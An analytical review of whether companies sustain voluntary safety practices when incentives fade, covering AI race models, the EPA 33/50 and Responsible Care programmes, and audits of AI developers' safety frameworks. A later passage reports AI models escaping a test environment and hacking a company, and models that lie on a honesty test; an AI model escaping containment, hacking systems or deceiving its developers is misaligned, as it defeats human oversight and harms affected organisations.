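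Askell and colleagues assume that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, since late entrants can copy a leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also assume that companies choose only once between being careful and careless, which they think is probably too pessimistic, because companies that meet repeatedly can retaliate against one that cheats. On the other hand, each company in their model knows what the other has done, and AI companies often don't. The analysis shows which changes would help cooperation, but not how large those changes would have to be.

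A disaster caused by one developer could also destroy what the others have earned. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an essay in a series on modelling AI governance, gives an example in which two companies each get 1 if both act safely. Either can gamble to triple its own payoff, but with a 50% chance of wiping out both payoffs. If only one gambles, its expected payoff is 1.5 and the other's is 0.5. If both gamble, they avoid disaster only a quarter of the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.75. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both gamble. Even a company's interest in its own survival may therefore be too weak to keep it careful.

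The essay also simulates what happens when research becomes more productive. If safety becomes cheaper to produce, companies produce more of it and spend some of the savings on performance. If performance becomes cheaper, they improve performance but leave safety unchanged, because moving money into safety would protect their rival just as much and let the rival pull ahead. In these simulations, then, cheaper AI development does not by itself bring more safety. The simulations cover two identical companies and ignore losses to anyone else, so they probably understate how far private choices fall short of what the public would want.

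### Promises backed by punishment

If the market no longer rewards a practice, companies could agree to punish anyone who abandons it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which costs 1, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. After about 100 rounds, the winner gets a prize of 10,000, but a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

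Without an agreement, developers' behaviour depends on the chance of disaster. With these numbers, self-interest is enough to make them careful if that chance is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would earn more in total by being careful, but each is tempted to skip the precautions. Below 33%, they earn more in total by taking the risk. The two boundaries are 1 − 1/(3s) and 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of a careless developer, so the range in which individual and joint interests conflict moves upwards as skipping precautions saves more time.

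Han and colleagues then let developers promise, before the race starts, to be careful. The promise binds only if both developers make it. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution cuts the violator's speed by 1, to 0.5. A developer that never promised goes unpunished.

This works better in the simulations than having no promises. Where the chance of disaster is moderately above 33%, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise if the other side makes it too, and punish cheats. The commitment is conditional, since the strategy skips precautions when the other side refuses to promise, and the threat to do so is part of why it succeeds.

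The results depend on how much speed a developer loses by punishing another. If it loses only 0.3 of its own speed to slow a cheat by 1, developers largely keep their promises. If it loses 1, some developers promise to be careful and then cheat. A sanction can therefore replace a lost private motive, but somebody must still have a motive to impose it. In the model, an institution outside the race avoids this problem because Han and colleagues do not count what it gives up to punish.

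Han and colleagues also compare this system with one that punishes every careless developer, whether or not it made a promise. When punishment is cheap and severe, blanket punishment makes developers careful even where the chance of disaster is below 33%, which they call over-regulation. But their measure of social welfare includes only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster in the model wipes out the careless developer's winnings without hurting anyone else. If it also harmed the public, the risk worth tolerating would be far lower than 33%, and much of what they call over-regulation could be sensible. The model also assumes that developers see every broken promise, which removes the detection problem that was important in the reputation example.

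### When companies share the work of safety

Most people use AI through products that other companies build on a developer's model, and each company can leave some of the safety work to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an economic model in which a developer makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it, for example for medical use. The developer first brings the system up to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise that level. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each unit of improvement costs a company more than its last one.

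In the model's simplest example, with the revenue split equally, the developer contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist will do all the work needed to comply as long as it doesn't lose money. The final level is then 0.49, slightly lower than without the law. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.005.

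The damage can be larger than 0.01. Under the same assumptions, any legal minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a badly chosen law could cut safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires in every version of this simple model in which both companies get a share of the revenue. The developer had been investing in safety because the specialist would not make up the difference. The law requires the specialist to make it up, which in effect removes the developer's private motive to invest.

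A stronger law that covers both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both companies would like to make this deal privately, but once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it agreed to. The law makes the agreement credible by holding the specialist to its part. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, but only if it also binds their partners.

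Customers in this model pay for every improvement in safety, so it describes defects that buyers notice better than it describes dangers to outsiders. The two companies also have no competitors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds competition among the companies that use an AI model, but keeps a single provider. In one example, several travel agencies use the same AI model for customer service, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents, for example by collecting more training data.

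Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Each tries to have fewer accidents than the others, because this lowers its costs and means it can take business from them. But competition doesn't always raise total investment, because it also reduces profits, and an agency with fewer sales gains less from preventing accidents.

The provider is more likely to invest too little, because it gains from safety only through the fees it negotiates with each agency. Suppose an improvement would cost the provider 20 and save each of ten agencies 3. The improvement is worth 30 in total, but if the provider can capture only half of that in higher fees, it gets 15 and doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would be willing to pay more between them, but each negotiates its own fee and has no reason to pay for the others. In the economic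 model, the provider invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges by use, because usage fees discourage agencies from using the AI model and leave less profit to share.

Tsoy's equations also predict a gradual decline when the private motive weakens, unlike the sudden stop in the reputation example. Suppose that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and that the agencies do some of the safety work themselves. If the penalty for accidents then falls by half, because customers become more forgiving or fines are lower, total investment in safety falls by about 29%. The predictions differ because Tsoy's companies choose how much to invest and bear the cost of accidents directly, rather than making a promise they could secretly break.

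In this model, a legal minimum below what the agencies would do anyway changes nothing, and a higher one raises investment. Besley and Ghatak also predict that a weak standard leaves the total unchanged, but in their model firms that were doing more than the law required cut back. Tsoy attributes the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues found to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition directly. Nobody has tested which set of assumptions is closest to the real AI industry. The disagreement is a reason to check whether a new rule allows some companies to do less, instead of assuming that any rule is better than none.

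Stricter standards also reduce profits in Tsoy's model, and could lead agencies to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Subsidies avoid that problem but cost the government money. These conclusions assume that enforcement is perfect, that agencies are similar, and that AI doesn't let one agency drive out the rest.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Fear of losing customers gives a travel agency a useful private motive to prevent those errors, because the agency bears the losses from many of them. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards against someone using the same model to design a weapon, since almost none of that harm would fall on the agency.

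## Did voluntary safety programmes in other industries outlast their incentives?

In most economic models, companies cut back on voluntary efforts when the reward for them falls. To test this, researchers need a programme whose results were measured both before and after it ended. The closest example is a pollution programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran from 1991 to 1995. Two longer-lived schemes, in the chemical and nuclear industries, help explain why some voluntary efforts achieve more than others.

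### The 33/50 programme

The EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. Companies set their own targets and methods, and they faced no penalty for staying out or falling short. Those that joined got certificates, good publicity and technical advice. According to the EPA's final record of the programme (1999), nearly 1,300 companies joined, which was 13% of those eligible, but they had produced more than 60% of the releases.

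US factories above a certain size also had to report their toxic releases every year to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. This requirement was separate from the programme and continued after it ended, so researchers could compare participants with other companies for years afterwards.

Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, and industry reached the 50% goal a year early. Participants cut their releases by 64% and other companies by 40%. But 28% of the total reduction came before 1991, when the EPA sent its first invitations. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, also required countries to phase out two of the chemicals. One of these, a solvent, accounted for a fifth of the reduction up to 1996. However, releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell by half by 1995.

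The EPA's totals give these average reductions per year:

| Period | Participants | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the programme | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| 1990–1995, during the programme | 14.6% | 8.5% |
| 1995–1996, the year after | 10.4% | 11.0% |

Before the programme began, participants were already cutting their releases about 7 percentage points a year faster than other companies. Their lead was about 6 points during the programme and disappeared the year after it ended. They may have slowed because the EPA had stopped rewarding them, but a single year is weak evidence, and a US ban on producing the two ozone-depleting chemicals took effect that January.

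### The self-selection problem

Companies that volunteer for a programme may differ from those that don't, which is known as the self-selection problem. Suppose two factories each release 100 tonnes of a chemical. One already plans to replace a solvent, which will cut its releases to 60 tonnes, so it joins the programme. The other has no such plan and stays out. Someone comparing the two would attribute the 40-tonne cut to the programme, although the programme caused none of it.

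It can also make a useful programme look useless. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that companies that find it hard to reduce pollution may join to learn from others. They could then do worse than non-members even if the programme helped them.

Economists who tried to correct for self-selection in 33/50 reached opposite conclusions. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) studied 12,463 factories and found that participants reduced toxic releases at an annual rate 35% higher than non-participants did. The benefit came from factories that joined in the first year, while later joiners did no better than factories that stayed out.

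Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011) compared factories that had made their own commitment to the EPA with factories that had not, all within participating companies. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46% at the 126 committed factories and by 43% at the other 1,908. Vidovic and Khanna found no statistically significant effect of joining in two of their three main models, but did find a reduction in the third. They concluded that releases had fallen for reasons unrelated to the programme. According to Bi and Khanna, an earlier study by Vidovic and Khanna had found that the programme's apparent effect disappeared after accounting for earlier cuts and the general trend.

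This comparison would understate the programme's benefit if a company's pledge led it to clean up all its factories, because the uncommitted ones would have improved too. However, Vidovic and Khanna also found no significant effect in a broader sample of 8,583 factories, including some owned by companies that never joined.

### What happened after 1995

*Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) followed about 20,000 factories until 2013 and reported that participants cut their emissions of toxic chemicals that the programme did not cover by up to 27% while it ran and up to 60% afterwards. If that is right, the programme had a large spillover that outlasted it by almost two decades.

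The two headline figures come from different statistical models. The simpler model compares the change in participants' emissions with the change at other factories. For chemicals outside the programme, it estimates reductions of 10% during the programme, 26% from 1996 to 2004 and 58% from 2005 to 2013. For the 17 targeted chemicals, the reductions were 25%, 33% and 28%, and the differences between those periods were not statistically significant. Even these percentages are too high, because Hoang and colleagues took them directly from a model that uses logarithms without converting them. With the conversion, the 58% reduction becomes about 44%.

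The simpler model assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme. Hoang and colleagues found similar trends before 1991 when they weighted emissions by toxicity, but in the EPA's unweighted totals, participants were already improving much faster.

Their second model tries to avoid this problem by using the EPA's first 600 invitations. Companies invited early were more likely to join, so the invitations could help isolate the programme's effect if they had no other connection with pollution. Hoang and colleagues say the EPA chose these companies for their *Fortune* magazine ranking, not their emissions. But the EPA's own record describes them as the companies with the largest releases. Such companies may have had more scope to cut pollution and faced more pressure to do so. A third model showed no reduction in chemicals outside the programme, but it failed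 a statistical check and its results may be biased.

The study also counted measures that prevent pollution at its source, such as replacing a toxic solvent or redesigning a process. During the programme, participants adopted an average of 0.6 more of these measures per factory each year for the targeted chemicals than non-participants did. The difference was 0.1 from 1996 to 2004 and zero after that. For other chemicals, it fell from 1.9 to 1.0 and then to 0.4 over the same periods.

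Existing measures may have kept working after companies stopped adding new ones, since a factory that has replaced a solvent has little reason to bring it back. That could explain a lasting reduction, but it is a less convincing explanation for one that more than doubled long after the programme ended. Or participants may have been companies that would have kept reducing pollution anyway.

*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017), by the same researchers, looked more closely at what companies did. The EPA prefers companies to avoid creating waste, then to recycle it, then to burn it for energy, and only then to treat it to make it less harmful. During the programme, participation made a factory 9 percentage points more likely to adopt prevention measures for the targeted chemicals and 35 points more likely to treat its waste. From 1996 to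 2004, participants were 5 points less likely than other factories to adopt new prevention measures, but still 31 points more likely to treat waste.

McGuire and colleagues describe a crowding-out effect, in which a programme that rewards only results leads companies towards less desirable methods. Participants treated a growing share of their waste, mainly instead of burning it for energy. Prevention at source was not crowded out at first, because participants also did more of it while the programme ran, but that increase did not last. This pattern is consistent with sunk costs, because participants had already paid for their treatment equipment, while each new prevention measure required more work. But there is no data on these practices from before the programme, so participants may already have treated more of their waste.

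Other studies of the first few years after 1995 also have conflicting results. Bi and Khanna report that Innes and Sam (2008) found lower emissions among participants from 1996 to 1998. In a later paper, which McGuire and colleagues cite, Bi and Khanna found no effect in the two years after the programme ended.

In 1995, participants lost the EPA's certificates and publicity, but they still had to report their releases to the public, and they expected stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants from 2000. 33/50 therefore shows what happened when companies lost only part of their private incentive. Most plausibly, they kept running equipment they already had but made less effort to find new ways of preventing pollution. It remains unclear how much of the improvement the programme caused.

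### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created a voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company had a reason to want its competitors to improve.

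The chemical industry's main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning, but did not require any specific reduction in emissions. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

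King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members of the voluntary programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They had stronger grounds for concluding that members did not improve faster.

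Total emissions from the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at roughly the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have diverted public attention towards companies outside the programme. Membership could also protect a company after an accident by letting it show that it had followed accepted practice.

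Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with self-selection more thoroughly. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The company then has less to do to meet Responsible Care's requirements, so it is more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant part of a member company too. The pressure in New Jersey gives the company no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. The researchers used cases like this to estimate the effect of membership separately from a plant's own reasons for reducing pollution. The method would fail if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey also made it cheaper to reduce pollution in Louisiana.

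The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, equivalent to about four years of pollution cuts at the industry's average rate. The earlier draft found increases of 7% to 9% in some models of air pollution per employee and no effect in others, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Neither version found that members reduced pollution on average.

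The association later required outside certification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger date the change to 2002, and Hoang and colleagues date outside auditing to 2005. There seems to be no good estimate of whether this reduced pollution. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without showing that the system works. ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside certification, offers some indirect evidence that certification helps. Hoang and colleagues cite two studies in which companies that adopted the standard reduced their emissions.

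The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme kept its members long after the immediate crisis, but its survival is poor evidence of a lasting public benefit. Companies had joined to repair the industry's reputation, and they could benefit from any improvement in that reputation without reducing their own pollution.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit nuclear plants and assess how safely they are run. Like chemical companies after Bhopal, the plants' owners had a shared reputation to protect.

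The scholar Joseph Rees studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. The institute had fewer companies to watch, and it could turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Government regulation also limited competition between the companies, so one that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival.

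The institute used this power sparingly. King and Lenox report that it had twice passed its findings to the commission, which could then carry out an inspection, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Insurers added financial pressure by taking the institute's assessments into account. Plant managers therefore had reasons beyond embarrassment in front of colleagues to act on a critical review.

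The evidence that the institute worked comes largely from Rees's account. A statistical test like those of Responsible Care would be difficult, because no comparable group of American nuclear plants was outside the scheme. The institute's history also cannot show whether peer review would continue without strong incentives, since the regulator remained in place throughout. It does suggest that companies can keep a voluntary system effective for a long time if somebody with real power acts on what its inspectors find.

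### What carries over to AI developers

AI has few frontier developers, which should make it easier for them to monitor one another, as nuclear companies do. But they compete for customers in a way that regulated electricity companies did not, so acting on a critical review could cost them more. Peer review would also be less effective if developers could ignore its findings, so an AI institute like the nuclear industry's would probably need a regulator's backing.

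A small industry is also harder to study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, almost all companies tend to join a programme at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison group. Most leading AI developers adopted safety frameworks within about two years of one another. If their testing improved afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the frameworks caused the improvement or whether governments, customers and better methods would have produced it anyway.

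The lasting gains from the EPA's 33/50 programme may be harder to reproduce in AI, where safeguards can stop working when a new model arrives. Toluene did not change between 1988 and 1995, so equipment that treated it kept working. Searching for new dangers in AI models is more like pollution prevention, which participants cut back on after the EPA stopped rewarding them.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required companies to publish their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Even with compulsory reports from thousands of factories, economists disagreed about whether the 33/50 programme worked. AI safety has no standard measure comparable to tonnes of a chemical released. Developers choose many of their own tests, and the worst outcomes are too rare to track through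 yearly counts. Outsiders can at least check whether AI developers kept their promises.

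## Have AI developers kept their safety commitments?

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can rewrite it instead of breaking it, but rewriting leaves clearer evidence because anyone who saved the old text can compare it with the new one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared old and new versions of seven AI developers' safety frameworks. When the companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere 75% of the time. Their own accounts of what was new did not clearly identify 64% of all changes.

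### How developers rewrote their frameworks

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and followed each commitment from the older text to the newer one. A commitment was any statement that the company must, will or may do something. Zhu counted a change only if it affected what the commitment required, such as who had to act, when, how firmly, or what would follow from a bad test result.

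Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of the revision disclosed the change. Meta disclosed that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. It described this in its list of changes as "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't tell readers that discussions could become half as frequent. OpenAI replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models with a clause that left outside testing to its discretion, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes.

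The 64% figure includes both vague mentions like Microsoft's and omissions like OpenAI's. Omissions alone made up 30% of changes. The results by developer, which combine Zhu's figures for each revision, are as follows:

| Developer | Revisions compared | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | New commitments | Changes not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 88% | 48 | 62% |
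| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 94% | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 59% | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 46% | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 69% | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 73% | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 65% | 22 | No account published |

The 75% figure sounds worse than it is because it leaves out unchanged commitments and new ones. The older versions contained 536 commitments, counting a commitment again each time a company revised its framework. Developers strengthened 14% of these, left 43% unchanged, and weakened, removed or moved the other 43%. They also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the weakened share of changes falls from 75% to 48%. Counts can't settle whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a single lost commitment may matter more than several new ones.

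Anthropic's share is high partly because its early frameworks contained more commitments than any other company's. The figures also cover only two of its revisions. In a smaller revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, it left 56 commitments unchanged, weakened four and added one.

Companies were least likely to clearly identify changes to governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. They failed to clearly identify 78% of these changes, compared with 72% for testing methods, 53% for what must happen after a test result, and 46% for which dangers the company tests for. Each category contains few changes, and Zhu draws no conclusions from the differences.

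Developers also tended to remove numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind had set one of its warning levels at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It changed this to acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Removing the number makes it harder for outsiders to show that a company has crossed its own threshold.

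Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. They left out similar shares of both entirely (33% and 30%), so the gap arose mostly because they described weakened commitments more vaguely. The evidence for this difference is modest. Zhu's main statistical test treats every change as independent, although a company may write up a whole revision at once. However, the difference did appear in seven of the eight revisions for which companies gave an account of the changes.

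Zhu considers two explanations. The people who write these accounts may overlook details and record only the main themes of a revision. That would explain the gaps, but not why the omissions tend to favour the company. Or companies may prefer to advertise what they have added. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the writers are the people who championed the new features.

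### An AI model as coder

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first classified all 710 entries in the study using written rules. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually, including the least certain ones, and checked a sample of 45 from the rest, changing one label. Claude then repeated the classification three times without seeing the earlier labels, and Zhu re-examined all 249 entries where any new label differed from the existing one.

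Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was at least 0.90 among the three repeat runs on what had happened to a commitment. Two other Claude models then labelled a sample of fifty entries, and their alpha with Zhu was 0.92 on the same question. It was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced a change, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

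The finding that most changes were weakenings is therefore more reliable than the findings about disclosure. Zhu's re-examination lowered the share of complete omissions from 53% to 30%, but the broader figure only from 67% to 64%. Zhu was the only human who classified the entries, so mistakes in Zhu's rules could affect every check. All the models also came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, though Anthropic's results show little sign of favouritism.

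### Promises to the White House

Comparing texts doesn't show whether a company kept its promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept eight promises to the US government. Seven companies made these promises in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders for finding flaws, and labelling AI-generated images and sound.

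The researchers turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently answered every question for each company, and the whole team settled the quarter of cases where the two disagreed. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company got no credit for a promise it kept privately.

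The average score was 52%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies. The first seven companies to sign did better than the next eight, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the promises fitted the earlier signatories' existing business more closely. The same self-selection problem made it difficult to judge the 33/50 pollution programme.

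Scores also varied by type of promise. The average was 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound, but most companies got full marks because they made no such content. The seven that made some averaged 84%. The average was 34% for letting outsiders report flaws and 17% for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The low scores for protecting weights are weak evidence of broken promises, because companies have commercial reasons to protect their weights and good reasons to keep their methods secret, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

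Every company published information about what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let a US government institute test their models, and only those two showed that their own testing covered all the dangers named in the pledge. No company showed that it had helped the public understand the technology. This suggests that companies most readily do what helps sell their products. But the study doesn't compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed, so it cannot show whether the pledge changed what they did.

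### Grading frameworks and companies

A company can easily keep a vague promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much companies had promised by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write its framework.

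The researchers deliberately set a high standard, so a low score doesn't prove negligence. But a company that copied the best provision on each point from its rivals would have scored 54%, three times the median. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on finding previously unknown kinds of risk. OpenAI had promised a dedicated programme for this, but its later framework did not include one.

Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise to act when one becomes dangerous, but it may not keep that promise as its models get closer to that point.

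The *AI Safety Index* grades AI developers on their conduct as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings in six areas, and sent them a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Anthropic came first with an average of 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from a D to a D+ and xAI had fallen from a D to an F.

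The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and this affects what it measures. One of the 37 headings covers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that kept all its own promises could still lose credit for rejecting the institute's policy. The outside experts reduce this bias, but they still work from evidence that the institute chose, and much of it comes from the companies.

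The index is more useful when it compares a company's policy with its record. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have some policy or procedure for employees who report wrongdoing. The reviewers found that none of the three had a record consistent with its policy, and they especially criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

Zhu notes that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly rating of how much developers disclose about their models, also found that transparency improved at first and then declined. This decline is a separate problem from broken promises, but it makes them harder to detect.

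### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies' policies, has accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of not following their own frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case against each company and reports the replies from Google and xAI.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It said it was treating the model as "High capability" in cybersecurity, a first for the company, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

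OpenAI disagreed, calling the wording of its framework "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal safety advisers had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release in any case.

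The argument resumed in July, after two other OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to satisfy OpenAI's stricter reading of the rule. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), critics asked where the safeguards were and whether the models had reached the framework's highest danger level. OpenAI did not answer the second question directly, but said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The hack shows the danger of tying a safeguard to an ability that the company cannot measure well, though it does not prove that the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same in February.

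On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google had published those in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run further evaluations and found the model safe enough to release.

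Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update and published a separate *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) also describes the Deep Think upgrade as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But even if Google was right about the underlying model, a jump of more than 50 percentage points looks like a material increase. Google may have kept its promise to test if it ran further evaluations before the launch, but outsiders couldn't check because it didn't publish the results at the time.

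In August 2025, xAI published a framework saying it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when the model can act on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. Zhu found that in June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about judging whether risks were acceptable, without explaining the change.

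### Did weaker incentives cause this?

In each of these disputes, the company interpreted its own rule in a way that let it release the model, as one would expect if delay is expensive and nobody outside the company can overrule it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

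However, the Midas Project looks for violations, so we cannot use its three cases to estimate how often developers fail to follow their own rules. If a company delays a release for two weeks to finish its tests, the public may never hear about it.

Weaker written commitments don't always mean weaker safety practices either. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may improve its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes. A company may also promise less because breaking a detailed promise could now have legal consequences. In that case, its incentive to test its models may be as strong as before.

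Some changes to commitments may reflect learning. Anthropic used to require a full assessment when a model was notably more capable, defined partly as a fourfold increase in a measure of computing power. In 2026 it replaced this trigger with risk reports every three to six months. Zhu counts the change as a weakening because a sudden jump in ability no longer triggers an assessment. But a regular report might reveal a danger that the old trigger missed, and is harder to postpone by arguing about how to measure computing power.

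None of these studies shows that a weaker incentive caused a weaker practice, because none separates the effect of the incentive from the effects of other changes. Researchers would need a case in which the incentive changed and little else did. The 33/50 programme came close, whereas AI developers saw competition, politics, regulation and technical knowledge all change within about two years.

The record fits one prediction of the reputation model, that a company under pressure will keep its visible practices longer than its hidden ones. Customers and journalists would notice if a framework disappeared, and all seven developers in Zhu's comparison continued to publish theirs. Most of the weakening was in individual clauses, which few people read. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could show that hidden testing had also declined.

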